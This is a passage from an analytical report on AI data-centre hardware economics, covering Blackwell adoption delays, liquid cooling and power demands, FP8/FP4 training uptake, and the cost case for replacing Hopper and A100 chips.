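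Blackwell's benchmark speeds have also risen over time. According to Nvidia, the GB200's speed per GPU rose by 42% between June and November 2025, though part of that came from switching to FP4. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* repeats Nvidia figures that put the GB300 at 1,088 teraFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 in November 2025 and 1,648 in June 2026. A developer comparing a mature H100 cluster with a new Blackwell one in early 2025 would have seen a much smaller gain than the same hardware offered a year later.

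### Racks, cooling and construction

Some of the delay in adopting Blackwell happened before customers received the chips. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reported that Nvidia was making and selling Hoppers for longer to compensate for Blackwell's production problems. GB200 racks then overheated, leaked coolant and had faulty connections. Suppliers began shipping them at the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, which cites the Financial Times.

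Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta opened with GB200s ten months after Blackwell's first volume shipments. The racks became available more than three months into that period, about six and a half months before the openings.

TechPowerUp, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but that OpenAI asked for older Hopper chips in the meantime because Blackwell was delayed. The site may be Microsoft's Goodyear campus near Phoenix, which has H100s.

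The racks also need different buildings. A rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs can draw up to 120 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat*. That is as much as a dozen eight-GPU H200 servers, and air cannot remove that much heat from one cabinet fast enough. The owner of an air-cooled Hopper site would need to install liquid cooling and new power lines before using these racks, and might have to shut down the existing cluster during the work.

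Chipmakers offer ways around this, usually with some loss of performance. Before Blackwell's release, SemiAnalysis described an air-cooled version, the B100, designed to fit existing H100 systems at 700 watts. It would have been 77% faster than the H100 at 16 bits, while the liquid-cooled GB200 would have been 153% faster. Supermicro entered both air-cooled and liquid-cooled B300 servers in the June 2026 benchmark. An air-cooled hall can therefore use Blackwells in groups of eight. But each B300 server may need almost 50% more power than an H200 server, so fewer will fit within the same power limit.

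A new data center often takes one to two years to build, but the owner can order the chips late in the project, as at Fairwater Atlanta. Choosing the cooling and power equipment too early is a greater risk than choosing the chips too early. A company that planned an air-cooled building in 2023 could find it poorly suited to the racks on sale when it opened.

Rubin may avoid some of these problems. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes its 72-GPU rack as the second generation of the design that Nvidia introduced with the GB200. Sites that already have liquid cooling for Blackwell racks should need fewer changes than air-cooled Hopper sites did. The late-2027 dates for the first very large Rubin sites therefore probably depend more on construction and chip supply than on learning to use a new kind of rack.

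### Slow adoption of FP8 and FP4

A new chip's highest advertised speed usually depends on a number format that developers do not yet use for training. IFP cites Epoch AI's finding that new formats took three to four years to become widespread in past cycles. Similarly, FP8 arrived with Hopper in 2022 and was still in early adoption in 2025.

Developers hesitate to train in FP8 partly because using fewer bits can make a model worse, and a failed run wastes weeks of work on an expensive cluster. The speedup is also smaller than the doubling of Hopper's peak speed suggests. In Patel and Nishball's tests, FP8 made training about 1.6 times as fast for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.5 times as fast for the GPT-3-sized one.

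FP4 moved from research into benchmarks within a year of Blackwell's first shipments. Nvidia made the first FP4 training entries in MLPerf in November 2025. It used its own format, NVFP4, for every language model in the benchmark but switched to FP8 for the last few training steps to recover accuracy. MLCommons (2026) reported that entrants had several competing methods by June 2026. The investor website What The Chip Happened counted 64 FP4 entries among 227 results, 39 in Nvidia's format and 25 in the MXFP4 format favoured by AMD. Cisco, Dell and several others still used FP8 and 16-bit formats on their Nvidia systems.

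The speedup from using FP4 instead of FP8 varies widely between models. On the 405-billion-parameter Llama test, Nvidia's FP4 entries were up to 1.4 times as fast as the previous round's FP8 entries, though other software improvements contributed to the gain. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports an average gain of only 13% with eight B200s. Lambda's table lists the longer time under FP4, so the two columns are probably swapped.

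These tests show that FP4 can reach a required level of accuracy, but an MLPerf run covers only a small part of a frontier model's training. Nvidia's main research result before the benchmark was a 12-billion-parameter model. As of late 2026, no developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model mainly in FP4. OpenAI's gpt-oss models store many of their numbers in 4 bits, but IFP explains that their training mixed formats in a way that could not use Blackwell's faster FP4 circuits. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips did not support 4-bit training when IFP wrote.

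If developers adopt FP4 at the same pace as earlier formats, it will become common in training around 2028, when Rubin's successor is due. Until then, most developers upgrading from Hopper to the GB200 will get a gain closer to 2.2-fold than to 3.2-fold. Widespread FP4 training would make Hopper much less attractive. IFP estimates that a Hopper cluster would then offer only about 20% of a B300 cluster's speed per dollar.

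### When to keep chips and when to replace them

The 45% cost penalty applies to a company buying chips. A company that already owns Hoppers mainly has to pay for power, repairs and staff. The table uses IFP's prices and cost shares to separate the two cases. It compares clusters with the same 16-bit speed, because the A100 does not support FP8, and sets the cost of a new B300 cluster at 100. For the A100, it uses the speed without sparsity, which is half the figure in IFP's list.

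| Chips | Cost to buy and run | Energy cost alone | Server power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 145 | 15 | 1.5 |
| A100 | About 300 | 31 | 3.1 |

An owner of H200s thus pays about 15 for energy, while replacing them with enough B300s to match their speed would cost 100. Even A100s can be worth running if there is spare electricity. The comparison leaves out repairs and the rent that the owner could earn from someone else. Owners can still rent out older chips, as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows.

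When electricity is scarce, older chips use power that could run faster ones. Colossus 1 uses about 278 megawatts of IT power for its 200,000 Hoppers. The same supply could run about 128,000 GB200s at the power per GPU of Colossus 2's first cluster, providing 324,000 H100e of computing power. At Patel and Nishball's prices, those GB200s would cost around $6.9 billion.

Replacing the Hoppers with GB200s would add only 124,000 H100e, at about $56,000 each. Putting the GB200s at a new site would add all 324,000 and leave the old chips running. Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase of Colossus 2 works out to about $33,000 per H100e, including the building. Replacement would match that price only if SpaceXAI could refit the site for free and sell its old chips for about $14,000 each, well over half of what new H100s cost in 2025.

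Replacing Hopper with Blackwell therefore makes financial sense mainly when a company cannot get more power soon enough, or when the delay would cost it more than the chips. This is consistent with what happened at the largest sites, where Blackwell spread mainly through new construction. A company with a new building has to buy chips anyway, and the newest available generation gives it the most computing power from a fixed electricity supply.

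The case for replacing chips is stronger after two generations. If Colossus 1 had the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Fairwater Wisconsin's later buildings, its 278 megawatts would support about 660,000 H100e, more than three times what its Hopper chips provide.

Developers may replace older chips sooner for serving users than for training. IFP found that the H200 cost nearly as little as Blackwell for many serving workloads, but up to five times as much for others. SemiAnalysis' later tests with the DeepSeek R1 model show a much larger gap for the H100, which has less memory than the H200. At 54 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.59 on H100s and $0.082 on GB200s, about a sevenfold difference. At 100 tokens per second, the difference was twentyfold.

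A developer short of new chips might therefore gain more by using them to answer requests and leaving some training on Hopper, because the older chips' disadvantage is smaller in training. Training on Hopper works best for experiments and medium-sized runs that fit on an existing cluster. For its largest models, a developer needs many chips that work reliably together, so it has good reason to wait until a new generation's early faults are fixed and then switch to it quickly.
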